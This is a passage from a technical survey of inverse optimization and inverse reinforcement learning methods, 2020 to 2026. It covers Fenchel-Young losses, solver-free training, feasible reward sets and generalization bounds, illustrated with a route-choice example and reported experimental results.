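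A second test used traffic flows on a road network. The unknowns were how tolls and time of day affect each road's cost, and how a road's length affects its capacity. The gradient methods again had lower training and test losses than the alternatives. Tan and colleagues required the weights to be nonnegative and three of them to sum to one, because otherwise a trivial objective would have fitted perfectly.

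Some learned programs fitted every training decision and still failed badly on new ones. The best decision jumps as the context changes, and the training data may not show where. Tan and colleagues suggest that the most valuable observations lie on either side of a jump, as the trips at tolls of 5 and 6 dollars did in the route example. They do not know what kind of penalty would reliably improve predictions.

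Ties cause another difficulty because the squared decision loss depends on which optimal decision the solver returns. An interior-point solver typically returns one in the middle of the tied set. With two routes and a = 0, it puts half the trips on B, so the squared loss for a trip on B is 1/4, even though the distance to the nearest optimal decision is zero. Breaking ties this way gives some protection against trivial objectives, which the difference in learned cost does not.

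Tan and colleagues' experiments had no noise, and a single wrong record could make their feasibility requirement impossible to meet. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, allow observed decisions to be infeasible. One of their losses is the smallest shift that would make the observation both feasible and optimal. The other penalizes infeasibility and suboptimality separately. They assume the objective is known and linear, and describe the feasible set as a simple shape that the model stretches, rotates and moves according to the context.

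Ren and colleagues use a motivating example in which two generators must supply one unit of power, at unit costs of s and 1 − s. The cheaper one supplies everything, so output jumps at s = 0.5. A model that learns the feasible set can reproduce this jump, but one that learns only a quadratic objective cannot, because its outputs change linearly with s. Ren and colleagues replace the forward problem with its duality conditions, so they don't differentiate a solver. The training problem is still nonconvex in general, but special cases reduce to convex or mixed-integer programs, which standard solvers can handle.

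### Planners inside inverse reinforcement learning

A planner that always picks the best action has the same flat regions as a linear program, because a small change in reward rarely changes the action. Maximum entropy methods avoid these regions because the softmax makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, and the likelihood keeps the gradient large when the prediction is poor. For two routes with a = −6, the softmax puts 0.25 percent of trips on B. If the traveller takes B, the squared decision loss has a gradient of −0.005, while the negative log-likelihood has a gradient of −0.998. Both gradients include the softmax's tiny derivative, but the slope of the logarithm cancels it in the log-likelihood.

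For this reason, maximum entropy training, which compares observed with expected features, needs the planner's output but not its derivative. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, generate the trajectories for this comparison by solving an optimal control problem instead of sampling them at random. They report that their method needs fewer samples and learns faster.

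Differentiating the planner becomes useful when the loss depends on the plan in some other way. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives an example from planning, not inverse reinforcement learning. A network proposes actions and future states, and a planner turns them into a plan. To train the network on the quality of the plan, the method, like OptNet, differentiates the condition that the planner's objective has zero slope at the solution, then solves one linear system for the gradient. The derivation assumes the solution is not at a constraint, so it avoids the corners where gradients vanish. The gradient describes only the local optimum the planner found, which may not be the best plan.

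### Training without a solver

A differentiable layer normally solves one forward problem per observation in every pass through the data, and methods that add random noise can require several. For large problems, these solves are the main computational load in training, and several recent methods reduce it. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) calls the solver only periodically and uses the dual variables to guide training between calls.

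Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, do without the solver during training. A corner of a linear program is optimal if no neighbouring corner is cheaper, so they find the neighbours of each observed decision in advance. For a decision y with neighbours z, their loss is

Σ max(θᵀy − θᵀz, −ε),

where ε ≥ 0 is a margin beyond which a larger lead earns no further reward. Like the maximum optimality margin, this loss needs only observed decisions. The two are close relatives, because in the simplest case the cost difference between neighbouring corners is a reduced cost times the length of the move. With ε = 0, the zero objective would minimize the loss. Raising ε to 0.1 lowered regret by about 30 percent on random linear programs and on knapsack problems, and made almost no difference on shortest paths.

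On the random programs and knapsack problems, the method trained much faster than SPO+ with little loss of decision quality. It was least suited to shortest paths, where many sets of variables describe the same corner and finding neighbouring corners is slow. The method took longest on a 5 × 5 grid, the smallest problem in the comparison.

Some other solver-free methods do not need optimal decisions as training data. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) notes that methods like Berden and colleagues' do need them, either observed or precomputed, and proposes a loss that uses only recorded cost vectors. This suits predict-then-optimize but rules out inverse problems. Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, train a neural network to replace the solver on routing problems too hard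 to solve exactly at scale. The network learns from the objective and from penalties for broken constraints, without example solutions. The analyst then trains the prediction model through this network. On two kinds of routing problem, this gave better decisions than ordinary prediction and most of the decision-focused methods in the comparison, and took less training time, even counting the time to train the replacement solver.

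## One family of losses, 2020 to 2026

Several of the losses described so far have a gradient equal to the difference between two decisions, so an analyst can minimize them without differentiating a solver. *Learning with Fenchel-Young losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2020) gave a general method for constructing such losses in supervised learning. Later work applied the method to inverse optimization, where it explains much of how the suboptimality, softmax and margin losses are alike and how they differ.

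### The recipe

The recipe adds a function Ω(x), called a *regularizer*, to the forward problem's objective. The *Fenchel-Young loss* of an objective θ for an observed decision y is

L(θ; y) = θᵀy + Ω(y) − min over x in X of { θᵀx + Ω(x) }.

This is the suboptimality loss of y in the regularized problem. The name comes from an inequality in convex analysis, sᵀy ≤ Ω(y) + Ω\*(s), where Ω\*(s) is the maximum of sᵀx − Ω(x) over x. With s = −θ, the loss is the right side minus the left.

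The loss is never negative, because y is itself one of the candidates in the minimum. It is zero exactly when y solves the regularized problem. It is also convex in θ. To see this, rewrite it as

L(θ; y) = max over x of { θᵀ(y − x) + Ω(y) − Ω(x) }.

For each fixed x the expression in braces is linear in θ, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

For the gradient, let x̂ be the solution of the regularized problem under θ. Under any other objective θ′, the maximum is at least as large as the expression's value at x̂, so

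L(θ′; y) ≥ L(θ; y) + (θ′ − θ)ᵀ(y − x̂).

This makes y − x̂, the observed decision minus the predicted one, a subgradient, and the gradient if x̂ is the only solution. In papers that maximize a score instead of minimizing a cost, the subgradient has the opposite sign, predicted minus observed. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) point out in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* that none of these arguments requires Ω to be convex.

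When a neural network produces θ, the loss is no longer convex in the network's weights, but computing its gradient still requires only y − x̂ and the derivative of θ, not the derivative of the decision. *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Llinares-Lopez and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to networks that score input-output pairs in more complex ways, where training typically requires differentiating the search for the best output.

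### Members and non-members

Different regularizers give losses that researchers had invented separately. The right-hand column shows the loss of the zero objective on a single trip in the route example. A decision in that example is now the shares of trips on A, B and C.

| Regularizer Ω | Loss | Value at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Suboptimality loss, also called the structured perceptron loss | 0 |
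| Σ P log P, where P is a distribution over decisions | Softmax log loss (conditional random fields, maximum entropy) | log 3, or 1.10 |
| (λ/2)‖x‖² | Quadratic version | λ/3 |
| −Δ(y, x), a margin | Structured hinge loss | 1, if any wrong route has a margin of 1 |
| −cᵀx, where c is the recorded cost vector | SPO+, with θ equal to twice the prediction | The largest regret of any route |

Only the suboptimality loss is zero at θ = 0. The other trivial objectives have the same loss as the zero objective in every row, because θᵀ(y − x) is zero for every feasible x. For the same reason, adding a trivial objective to a useful one does not change the loss. A regularizer therefore keeps a trivial objective from counting as a perfect fit, but it does not remove shaping rewards or node potentials from an estimate.

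The quadratic version also has a margin. Applied to shares of trips, its loss for a trip on B is zero only when A and C each cost at least λ more than B, whereas the softmax loss never reaches zero.

The decision loss and regret are outside the family because they jump as θ changes, which a convex function of this kind cannot do. The KKT loss is generally outside because its gradient is not a difference between decisions, although it can equal the suboptimality loss for linear objectives.

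### Matching the mean decision

If all observations share one forward problem and Ω does not depend on the observation, the gradient of the average loss is ȳ − x̂, where ȳ is the average observed decision and x̂ is the predicted decision. If θ can also vary freely, the loss is lowest when x̂ equals ȳ.

Without a regularizer, an interior average such as the 80/10/10 traveller's is optimal only under the zero objective. A quadratic regularizer makes each route less attractive as its share grows, so a mixture of all three routes is optimal when each route's cost plus λ times its share is equal for all three. For the 80/10/10 data, A and C must each cost 0.7λ more than B, which gives θ = (0.095λ, 0.064λ). This nonzero θ implies a value of 90 dollars an hour, the same as the softmax estimate. For the 40/30/30 data, A and C each cost 0.1λ more than B, so B is still the best route.

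The two regularizers can give different estimates from the same trips. With 80 trips on B, 15 on A and 5 on C, the estimated value of an hour is 39 dollars under the softmax regularizer and 61 under the quadratic one. Both estimates reproduce the shares exactly, so these trips give no reason to prefer either. Trips at other tolls might, because the two models predict different changes in the shares.

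The structured hinge loss belongs to the family but does not match means in this way. Its regularizer contains the observation y, so each trip has its own regularized problem, and the gradient compares y with a decision that the model would not predict after training. As a result, the loss can return the trivial objective when no option has a majority.

Mean matching also determines when an estimate is consistent. In a given context, the expected loss is lowest when the regularized prediction equals the mean decision. If the true θ gives the correct mean in every context, it minimizes the expected loss, whatever the distribution of the noise around the mean. Recovering θ then requires only contexts that distinguish it from the alternatives.

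If no θ gives the correct mean in every context, the estimate can be wrong even with perfect records. In an example without route C, the toll on B is 7 dollars on 90 percent of days and 9 dollars on the rest. Ten minutes are worth 8 dollars to the traveller, who therefore takes B at the lower toll and A at the higher one. The analyst fixes the weight on dollars at 1, estimates the worth w of ten minutes, and uses a quadratic regularizer with λ = 5. The model's share of trips on B is 1/2 + (w − toll)/10, limited to between 0 and 1. The model predicts B every time at the lower toll only if w is at least 12, and A every time at the higher toll only if w is at most 4. The loss is lowest at w = 11.20, where the predicted share is 92 percent at the lower toll and 72 percent at the higher one, which matches the observed average of 90 percent over all days. An analyst who solves the exact forward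 problem with w = 11.20 recommends B at both tolls. With λ = 1, the estimate is 8 and the recommendations are correct.

### Margins for decisions with continuous parts

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues reached the hinge loss from inverse optimization. For noise-free data, they look for the fitting objective that best withstands small changes in the data, which they call the incenter. This leads to a requirement that each alternative cost more than the observed decision by an amount that grows with the distance between them. Allowing violations gives their *augmented suboptimality loss*:

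max over x of { θᵀ(φ(y) − φ(x)) + d(y, x) },

where φ lists the features of a decision and d is a distance. When d counts the components in which two decisions differ, the features are linear in the decision, and the training penalty is the Euclidean norm of θ, the method is the same as maximum margin planning.

The more general form is useful for decisions that are partly continuous, such as which depots to open and how much to ship from each. Counting differences makes little sense for quantities, but maximizing a distance over a continuous set is usually hard because distances are convex functions. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use the largest absolute difference in any continuous component as the distance. With u such components, this distance is the maximum of 2u linear functions, one for an increase and one for a decrease in each component. They can therefore treat 2u ordinary problems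 separately and use duality to combine them into one convex program.

That program has constraints for every possible setting of the integer variables, so it becomes too large for many routing problems. They give an algorithm for these problems that uses one randomly chosen observation per step and solves its inner problem only approximately. If the solution is within ε of the best, the inequality behind the subgradient still holds with ε subtracted from its right side. After T steps, the expected excess loss is at most of order 1/√T plus the average of the ε's, so early steps can use rough solutions as long as later ones are more precise.

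When an observed decision is infeasible, the loss can be negative. Replacing negative values with zero keeps the problem convex, but training then ignores those observations.

### Learning one decision at a time

The suboptimality loss has no regularizer to smooth it, but it does have the family's simple subgradient. Sakaue and colleagues use this to analyse an online method that Bärmann and co-authors proposed in 2017. In each round t, the analyst chooses an estimate θₜ, then sees the feasible set and the demonstrator's decision yₜ. Let x̂ₜ be the best decision under θₜ. The method's performance is the suboptimality loss plus the amount by which x̂ₜ is worse than yₜ under the true objective θ\*. As with the suboptimality loss and regret in predict-then-optimize, the sum simplifies to

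(θₜ − θ\*)ᵀ(yₜ − x̂ₜ),

which is the error in θₜ multiplied by the subgradient. Standard online algorithms keep the running total of such products small, even when an adversary picks the subgradients. Sakaue and colleagues use one that chooses the θ with the lowest total of past subgradients times θ, plus a penalty. The sum over T rounds then grows no faster than √T, so the average per round goes to zero.

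This bound holds even if the demonstrator does not choose optimally. Since the suboptimality loss is never negative, the bound implies that the recommended decisions are, on average, almost as good as the demonstrator's under the true objective. It does not imply that θₜ approaches θ\*, since many objectives can lead to the same decisions.

Sakaue and colleagues prove a stronger result when the demonstrator is optimal and optimal and suboptimal decisions differ in value by at least Δ. The total then stays below a constant of order 1/Δ², however many rounds there are. Such a gap is likely when the options are few and distinct, but unlikely when tolls vary continuously and near-ties occur.

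Clean data also make exact fitting possible. Kitaoka (2026), in *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs*, studies forward problems with integer variables, where every observation is optimal under the same unknown weight vector. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, subgradient descent on the suboptimality loss reaches exactly zero loss in finitely many steps, without smoothing. For a class of feasible sets that includes spanning trees, the number of steps is at most of order N²d⁴, up to polynomial factors in some basic constants, where N is the number of observations and d is the number of features. For general integer programs, the bound can grow exponentially with d.

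### A quadratic regularizer for noisy decisions

Li and colleagues propose the quadratic version for data with noisy decisions, where the suboptimality loss can converge to the wrong objective. They want the accuracy of the decision loss without its computational difficulty. Adapting a result from the 2022 work on energy networks, they bound the average squared distance between the decisions under the estimate and those under the true objective:

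decision error ≤ 2 × (regularization error) + (4/λ) × (excess loss).

The *regularization error* is the average squared distance between the smoothed and exact decisions under the estimate. The *excess loss* is the expected Fenchel-Young loss minus its minimum. A smaller λ reduces smoothing but multiplies the excess loss by a larger number, so an analyst with little data needs more smoothing.

Making λ small reduces the regularization error only if the estimate does not shrink with it. For the 80/10/10 data, the estimate is (0.095λ, 0.064λ), so halving λ halves the estimate and leaves the smoothed decision unchanged. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming a lower limit on the size of the cost vector. They also assume the model can match the mean decision, and they acknowledge that these assumptions may be strong.

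The matching assumption needs to be stronger than stated. As written, it requires a suitable parameter for each context but allows the parameter to differ between contexts. In the example with tolls of 7 and 9 dollars, 12 works for one toll and 4 for the other, but no single value works for both. At the minimizer, w = 11.20, the excess loss is zero and the right side of the bound is 0.054, but the actual decision error is 0.2. The bound holds if a single parameter matches the mean decision in every context.

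The paper's explicit finite-sample bound covers only feasible sets that are balls centred on the origin. On these sets, the quadratic regularizer doesn't change the decision until λ exceeds the length of the cost vector divided by the ball's radius. The paper gives no such result for polyhedra, which are more common in practice.

### Simulated data

In Li and colleagues' simulation Example A, the demonstrator divides up to 3 units among ten options. Option k has a unit cost of θₖ + uₖ, where every true θₖ is 0.5 and the context uₖ varies evenly between −1 and 1. The best decision puts all 3 units on the cheapest option if its cost is negative and otherwise uses none. Each component of the recorded decision includes standard normal noise. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions with 1,000 observations and λ = 0.1. The parameter error is the sum of the ten absolute errors.

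| Method | Parameter error, noisy | Decision error, noisy | Regret, noisy | Parameter error, no noise | Decision error, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young, quadratic | 0.38 | 1.33 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Semiparametric | 2.59 | 2.64 | 0.11 | 2.71 | 2.56 |
| Suboptimality (variational inequality) | 4.56 | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| KKT | 4.96 | 8.40 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

With noise, the Fenchel-Young estimate is much closer to the true parameters than any other estimate. An all-zero estimate would have a parameter error of 5, so the KKT and suboptimality methods recover almost nothing about the level of θ. But the suboptimality method's decisions are nearly as good as the Fenchel-Young method's, because an error in the common level of θ rarely matters. Adding the same amount to all ten costs does not change which option is cheapest. The right decision uses no option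 only when all ten costs are positive, which happens in about 6 percent of contexts under the true parameters.

Without noise, the ranking reverses, and the KKT and suboptimality methods recover the parameters and decisions more accurately. The quadratic regularizer then adds error, and there is no noise for it to correct. With noise, setting λ to zero gives much worse results than a small positive value, and for samples larger than 50, the errors fall and then rise as λ increases.

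The noise in these tests averages zero around the optimal decision. Li and colleagues also added noise to the costs before the demonstrator optimizes. In Example C, the decision has ten components, each of which lies between −1 and 1 and again has cost θₖ + uₖ. With noisy costs, the Fenchel-Young parameter error was still the lowest of the five methods, but more data did not reduce it. It was 1.67 with 100 observations and 1.69 with 1,000.

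Mean matching predicts this figure almost exactly. A model with θₖ = t has an average decision of −t, because it chooses −1 whenever uₖ is above −t and 1 otherwise, and the quadratic smoothing doesn't change the average. The demonstrator, with θₖ = 0.5 and normal noise in the cost, has an average decision of −0.33. The estimate therefore converges to 0.33 instead of 0.5, and ten errors of 0.17 add up to 1.7. The quadratic regularizer models the wrong kind of imperfection here. Berthet and colleagues' method can average over normal noise of the right size, which would give the correct mean in every context.

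Example B multiplies the context by the parameter, so the cost of component k is θₖuₖ and only the sign of θₖ affects the decision. The Fenchel-Young method produced perfect decisions with as few as 50 noisy observations, but its parameter error was still 2.19 with 1,000. The suboptimality method also produced perfect decisions, although its estimate was so close to zero that its parameter error was 5.50, the same as for an all-zero vector. The KKT and semiparametric estimates also had an error of 5.50, but they got half the components wrong, as random guessing would.

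No method could have learned the sizes of the parameters from these decisions, so the difference between 2.19 and 5.50 is not evidence of better estimation. Doubling λ would double the exact Fenchel-Young estimate without changing any decision. The parameter error was lowest when λ was about 0.25, presumably because the estimates then happened to be about the right size.

### Travel times in Los Angeles

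Li and colleagues also used travel times between 45 neighbouring districts of downtown Los Angeles in 2018 and 2019. The network has 93 links, and the context has 12 features, including wind speed, visibility and time of day. For each record, they computed the fastest path from the easternmost district to the westernmost and treated it as the observed decision. The inverse problem was to learn how the context affects the time on each link, using only the paths. They trained on a random 60 percent of the records and tested on the rest, repeating this 30 times.

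The results below are for one year of data (1,825 records). Relative regret is the extra travel time as a percentage of the fastest path's time.

| Method | Relative regret | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young, quadratic | 0.97% | 8 seconds |
| Maximum optimality margin | 4.96% | 647 seconds |
| KKT | 12.39% | 152 seconds |
| Semiparametric | 29.55% | 287 seconds |
| Suboptimality (variational inequality) | 41.51% | 107 seconds |

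The Fenchel-Young method also had the lowest regret with two years of data, at 0.84 percent compared with 3.26 percent for the maximum optimality margin. This is good evidence that it predicts paths well, but not evidence about drivers' preferences, because a solver computed every path from the recorded times. Even with low regret, the estimated link times could be off by any difference of node potentials.

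Some of the gap has other causes. Shortest paths usually violate the maximum optimality margin's assumption about the number of positive variables. The suboptimality method sometimes failed to find a solution, and Li and colleagues then used an all-zero estimate, which amounts to picking a path at random.

The running times reflect the algorithms as well as the losses. The Fenchel-Young method took gradient steps on small batches of records, while the other methods solved constrained programs that grew with the data. With Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' algorithm, an analyst could train the suboptimality and hinge losses in small steps too. The Fenchel-Young method's speed advantage also depends on the forward problem. In Example A, where each gradient step needs a solver, 100 noisy runs with 1,000 observations took 97 seconds with the Fenchel-Young method and 50 with the KKT method. Li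 and colleagues did not test the structured hinge loss or the softmax loss, so their results do not show whether the quadratic regularizer is better than these closely related alternatives.

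## From one objective to the set of possible objectives, 2021 to 2026

Every loss described so far returns a single estimate, even when many objectives fit the data. From the 80/10/10 trips, the normalized suboptimality loss gives a value of 24 dollars for an hour of the traveller's time, and the softmax gives 90. If the traveller had chosen B on every trip, the analyst could have concluded only that an hour is worth 24 dollars or more. In 2021, researchers in both fields began to describe the whole set of objectives that fit the data and to treat choosing one as a separate problem that needs justification.

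### Feasible reward sets

In inverse reinforcement learning, the *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. The formula derived from complementary slackness, r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − λ(s, a), describes this set exactly if the analyst knows the policy and the transition probabilities. In 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli and co-authors studied how well an analyst can estimate the set from samples. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* that this method needs a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action the analyst chooses. The analyst can also query what the demonstrator would do in any state. Even with this access, the number of samples needed grows so quickly with the number of states that Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship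 learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, call the task infeasible for large problems.

An estimated set needs its own measure of error. Kamoutsi and colleagues use a test from this line of work. For every recovered reward, there must be a truly feasible reward under which the recovered reward's best policy does nearly as well as the demonstrator. But the zero reward is always truly feasible, and under it every policy does as well as the demonstrator, so every recovered reward passes. The proof by Kamoutsi and colleagues does use a trivial reward, a shaping reward, for the comparison. The test becomes informative only after the analyst removes the trivial rewards from the feasible set.

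### Linear programs for large problems and fixed data

A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so the condition that λ(s, a) is never negative becomes infinitely many inequalities. Kamoutsi and colleagues write the reward and V as weighted sums of chosen functions and impose these inequalities only at randomly drawn state-action pairs. They also let each condition fail by up to ε. The demonstrator is then within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal, which is 11ε when γ = 0.9.

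However, the number of pairs needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the state-action space. With ten dimensions, halving the tolerance multiplies that number by about 1,000 (2¹⁰). Kamoutsi and colleagues recommend the method for small and medium-sized problems, and suggest that sampling pairs from the regions the demonstrator visits might reduce the number needed.

Often the analyst has only a fixed collection of trajectories and no simulator. Kim, Zhang and colleagues estimate both the occupancy measure and the transitions from these trajectories and relax the optimality conditions to allow for sampling error. The estimated set is still a polyhedron, so the analyst can add other information, such as comparisons between trajectories, as linear constraints. With n states, k actions and N long trajectories, the demonstrator's suboptimality under any reward in the set is at most of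 order √(nk/N), up to logarithmic factors.

This guarantee compares the demonstrator only with policies that visit each state-action pair at most a fixed multiple of the times the demonstrator does, so it does not cover actions the demonstrator never takes. For example, suppose the demonstrator always stays in state 1 of the two-state process. Under a reward of −1 for staying and 0 for everything else, the demonstrator ought to leave. This reward still meets every condition, even with unlimited data, because the trajectories contain no other action to compare with staying.

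The estimated set also contains the zero reward. Kim and colleagues avoid both by choosing the reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrator's return and that of a random policy. In their tests on random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, this method generally produced policies closer to the truly optimal one than maximum likelihood did.

Junca and Leiva instead use a prior to choose the cost, as Ahuja and Orlin did for linear programs. They look for a cost close to the prior and a policy that is optimal under that cost and does at least as well as the demonstrator's. They compute both by solving a game like Syed and Schapire's, except that the opponent is penalized for moving the cost away from the prior. Without that penalty, the problem reduces to the usual form of apprenticeship learning.

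### Choosing a point in the cone

In inverse optimization, the objectives that fit the observed decisions form a cone, and an analyst who has to recommend a decision must pick one of them. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) gives the choice with the smallest regret when an opponent selects both the true objective from the cone and the next decision problem. That choice is the *circumcenter*, the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains all of these objectives. If the angle α between this axis and the edge of the round cone is less than 90 degrees, the worst regret is sin α on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. For any α, there are sets of objectives for which no policy does better.

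The directions that fit one trip on B run from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), an angle of 68 degrees. The circumcenter is halfway between them and corresponds to a value of 89 dollars per hour, with a worst regret of sin 34°, or 0.56. After the trips at tolls of 5 and 6 dollars, the remaining directions span 4.4 degrees and the worst regret is 0.04.

With three or more weights, a centre chosen by its distance to the cone's corners can differ from one chosen by its distance to the sides. Suppose that the first of three weights is 1 and that the data confine the other two to a small triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.04, 0) and (0, 0.03). Each side of the triangle marks the weights at which an observed decision and an alternative are tied. The circumcenter, the point whose farthest corner is as close as possible, is at about (0.02, 0.015). This is practically on the longest side, so it leaves an observed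 decision almost tied with an alternative.

The incenter of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues withstands changes in the data best because the data determine the sides, and it is the direction farthest from the nearest side. If the cone has an interior, the analyst can find it by solving

minimize ‖θ‖ subject to θᵀx − θᵀy ≥ ‖x − y‖

for every observed decision y and every alternative x. This problem is convex. Finding the circumcenter is NP-hard in general, because even locating the fitting objective farthest from a given candidate is NP-hard. The incenter depends on the sides, which the data list directly, whereas the circumcenter depends on the corners. A box in 20 dimensions has 40 sides and more than a million corners.

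In 2025, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli proposed a third choice, the *centroid* (average) of a set of feasible rewards, and derived formulas for it. As with Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean, the best decision for the centroid has the lowest expected regret if all the rewards in the set are equally likely.

| Choice | Position in the triangle | What it minimizes or withstands | Computation |
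|---|---|---|---|
| Circumcenter | (0.020, 0.015) | Lowest worst-case regret | NP-hard in general |
| Incenter | (0.010, 0.010) | Largest disturbance to the data | Convex program |
| Centroid | (0.013, 0.010) | Lowest average regret if all are equally likely | Formulas for some reward sets |

None of these centres contains more information about the traveller than the cone did. Angles depend on units. If the analyst records prices in cents, the halfway direction for one trip on B implies a value of 48 dollars an hour instead of 89. The incenter also depends on which constraints count as sides of the cone. If the analyst imposes nonnegative weights as a separate restriction, the convex program returns (1.08, 0), which puts no weight on money.

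The circumcenter can also fail when decisions arrive one at a time and an opponent chooses the problems. When the circumcenter lies on the edge of the cone, the opponent can pose a problem with two options that are almost tied under it. The analyst chooses the wrong one, and the correct answer removes very little of the cone. Besbes and colleagues show that total regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They fix this by enclosing the cone in an elliptical one whose center is well inside, so that any mistake that adds much regret also removes a useful part. Regret over T rounds then grows at most in proportion to d⁴ log T, where d is the number of weights.

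### How often the decisions will be wrong

An analyst may care less about where the true objective is in the cone than about how often the chosen one will predict the wrong decision. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, answer this for demonstrators who are always optimal under one fixed θ, in contexts drawn independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − β, the observed type of decision fails to be optimal under the estimate in at most a fraction

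2(d + log(1/β))/T

of new contexts, where T is the number of observations. With 10 weights, 1,000 observations and 95 percent confidence, the limit is 2.6 percent.

Kamoutsi and colleagues' sampling of inequalities rests on the same theory, and the form of the bound follows from a short argument. Suppose the estimate is the unique minimizer of a convex function over the objectives that fit all the observations. Then there are at most d observations whose removal would change the estimate. Now take T + 1 observations in random order. If the last is not one of these, the first T give the same estimate as all T + 1, so that estimate fits the last observation. The chance that the estimate from the first T does not fit the next observation is therefore at most d/(T + 1).

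The bound does not prevent ties. In an example from the paper, the demonstrator picks two numbers a₁ and a₂ between −1 and 1, and the context s is 0 or 1. The true weights (1, −1, 2) give a score of a₁ + (2s − 1)a₂, so the demonstrator always sets a₁ = 1, and sets a₂ = −1 when s = 0 and a₂ = 1 when s = 1. Under the estimate (1, 0, 0), the score is just a₁, so every observed decision is optimal, but it would be equally optimal with any other value of a₂. The estimate is therefore a trivial objective for a₂.

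Fatemi and colleagues therefore use the incenter. If the cone almost surely has an interior, the same bound then applies to the probability that any decision other than the demonstrator's is optimal under the estimate. In their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 weights, the incenter also made the fewest wrong predictions of the three estimators they compared. They prove that no method can improve on the order d/T without further assumptions.

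Even this stronger result is about predicting decisions, not recovering parameters. In the same example, the weights (2, −2, 6) meet the incenter's conditions and predict every decision correctly, although they are not proportional to (1, −1, 2). Similarly, the choices of a traveller who always takes B at an unchanged toll can be predicted correctly even with the wrong weights. If the toll later changes, the new contexts no longer come from the distribution the theorem assumes. Fatemi and colleagues leave noisy decisions for future work.

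### When no demonstrator is optimal

When demonstrators are imperfect, the set of objectives that fit their behavior exactly may contain only trivial ones. Kim and colleagues (2026) enlarge this set by having the analyst specify an upper bound ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best return. Each bound gives one linear constraint on the reward and V. The feasible set consists of the rewards that satisfy all the constraints, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

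For example, suppose a traveller always takes route C, which is optimal only under the zero objective. But if the weights sum to one and the analyst assumes that C is never more than 2 worse than the best route, θ₁ must be between 0.2 and 0.33. The table gives the implied value of an hour for other limits on how much worse C can be.

| Declared largest shortfall | Possible value of an hour |
|---|---|
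| 1.5 | None |
| 1.6 | 23 to 24 dollars |
| 2 | 15 to 30 dollars |
| 5 | 0 to 120 dollars |

A traveller who values an hour at 30 dollars has a shortfall of exactly 2. Declaring that the shortfall is at most 5 would be true but nearly useless. Declaring that it is at most 1.6 would rule out the 30-dollar value and give a precise but wrong answer, and nothing in the trips would reveal the mistake.

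Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the set can be from the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal. One depends on how close some mixture of the demonstrators comes to that policy. The other can hold even when no demonstrator is good. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, there is a demonstrator whose constraint excludes that reward and whose declared shortfall is nearly exact under a correct reward, rather than just safely large.

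They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, so none was close to optimal. The table shows how suboptimal the truly optimal policy is under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one shortcut | Reward sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
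| Each knows one shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| The kth knows k shortcuts | Reward sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| The kth knows k shortcuts | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The demonstrators made systematic mistakes, which the softmax handles badly. A uniform reward would get a perfect score of zero, which is a weakness of the measure. Kim and colleagues guard against choosing such a reward by selecting the one that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy.

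A second test, which avoids the problem, used five demonstrators who each knew one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model learned to score sequences of tool calls. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct sequence above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32 percent across the different numbers of demonstrators, below the 50 percent that a constant reward would achieve.

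*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (October 2026) looks for weights under which the best decision is at least as good as the observed one in every component, rather than weights that explain the observed decision. Its *outperformance suboptimality loss* is the gap between the best score over all feasible decisions and the best score over those that match or beat the observed decision in every component.

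Suppose the traveller takes a route D that takes 25 minutes and costs 5 dollars, so it is slower and more expensive than B. No weights can make D optimal, so the suboptimality loss can't reach zero. With weights that sum to one, it is lowest at θ₁ = 2/7, where A and B tie. The new loss is zero for every θ₁ from 2/7 to 1, because B is then optimal and is better than D in both time and money. If the traveller takes C instead, the new loss equals the suboptimality loss, because neither A nor B is both faster and cheaper than C.

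The paper compares the two losses in 15 combinations of experiment and optimization method, on synthetic and real data. The new loss led to smaller shortfalls relative to the observed decisions in 14 of them. Because the new loss is designed to reduce these shortfalls, the result is evidence of better recommendations but not of more accurate estimates of anyone's preferences.

For some feasible sets, putting equal weights on all components makes the new loss zero whatever the demonstrator did, so the loss does not rule out this trivial objective. For example, all spanning trees of a network (the smallest sets of links that connect it) have the same number of links, so they all score the same under equal weights. The paper's guarantee for new contexts excludes such cases by requiring a unique best decision. With N observations, its bound shrinks like d/N, up to logarithmic factors.

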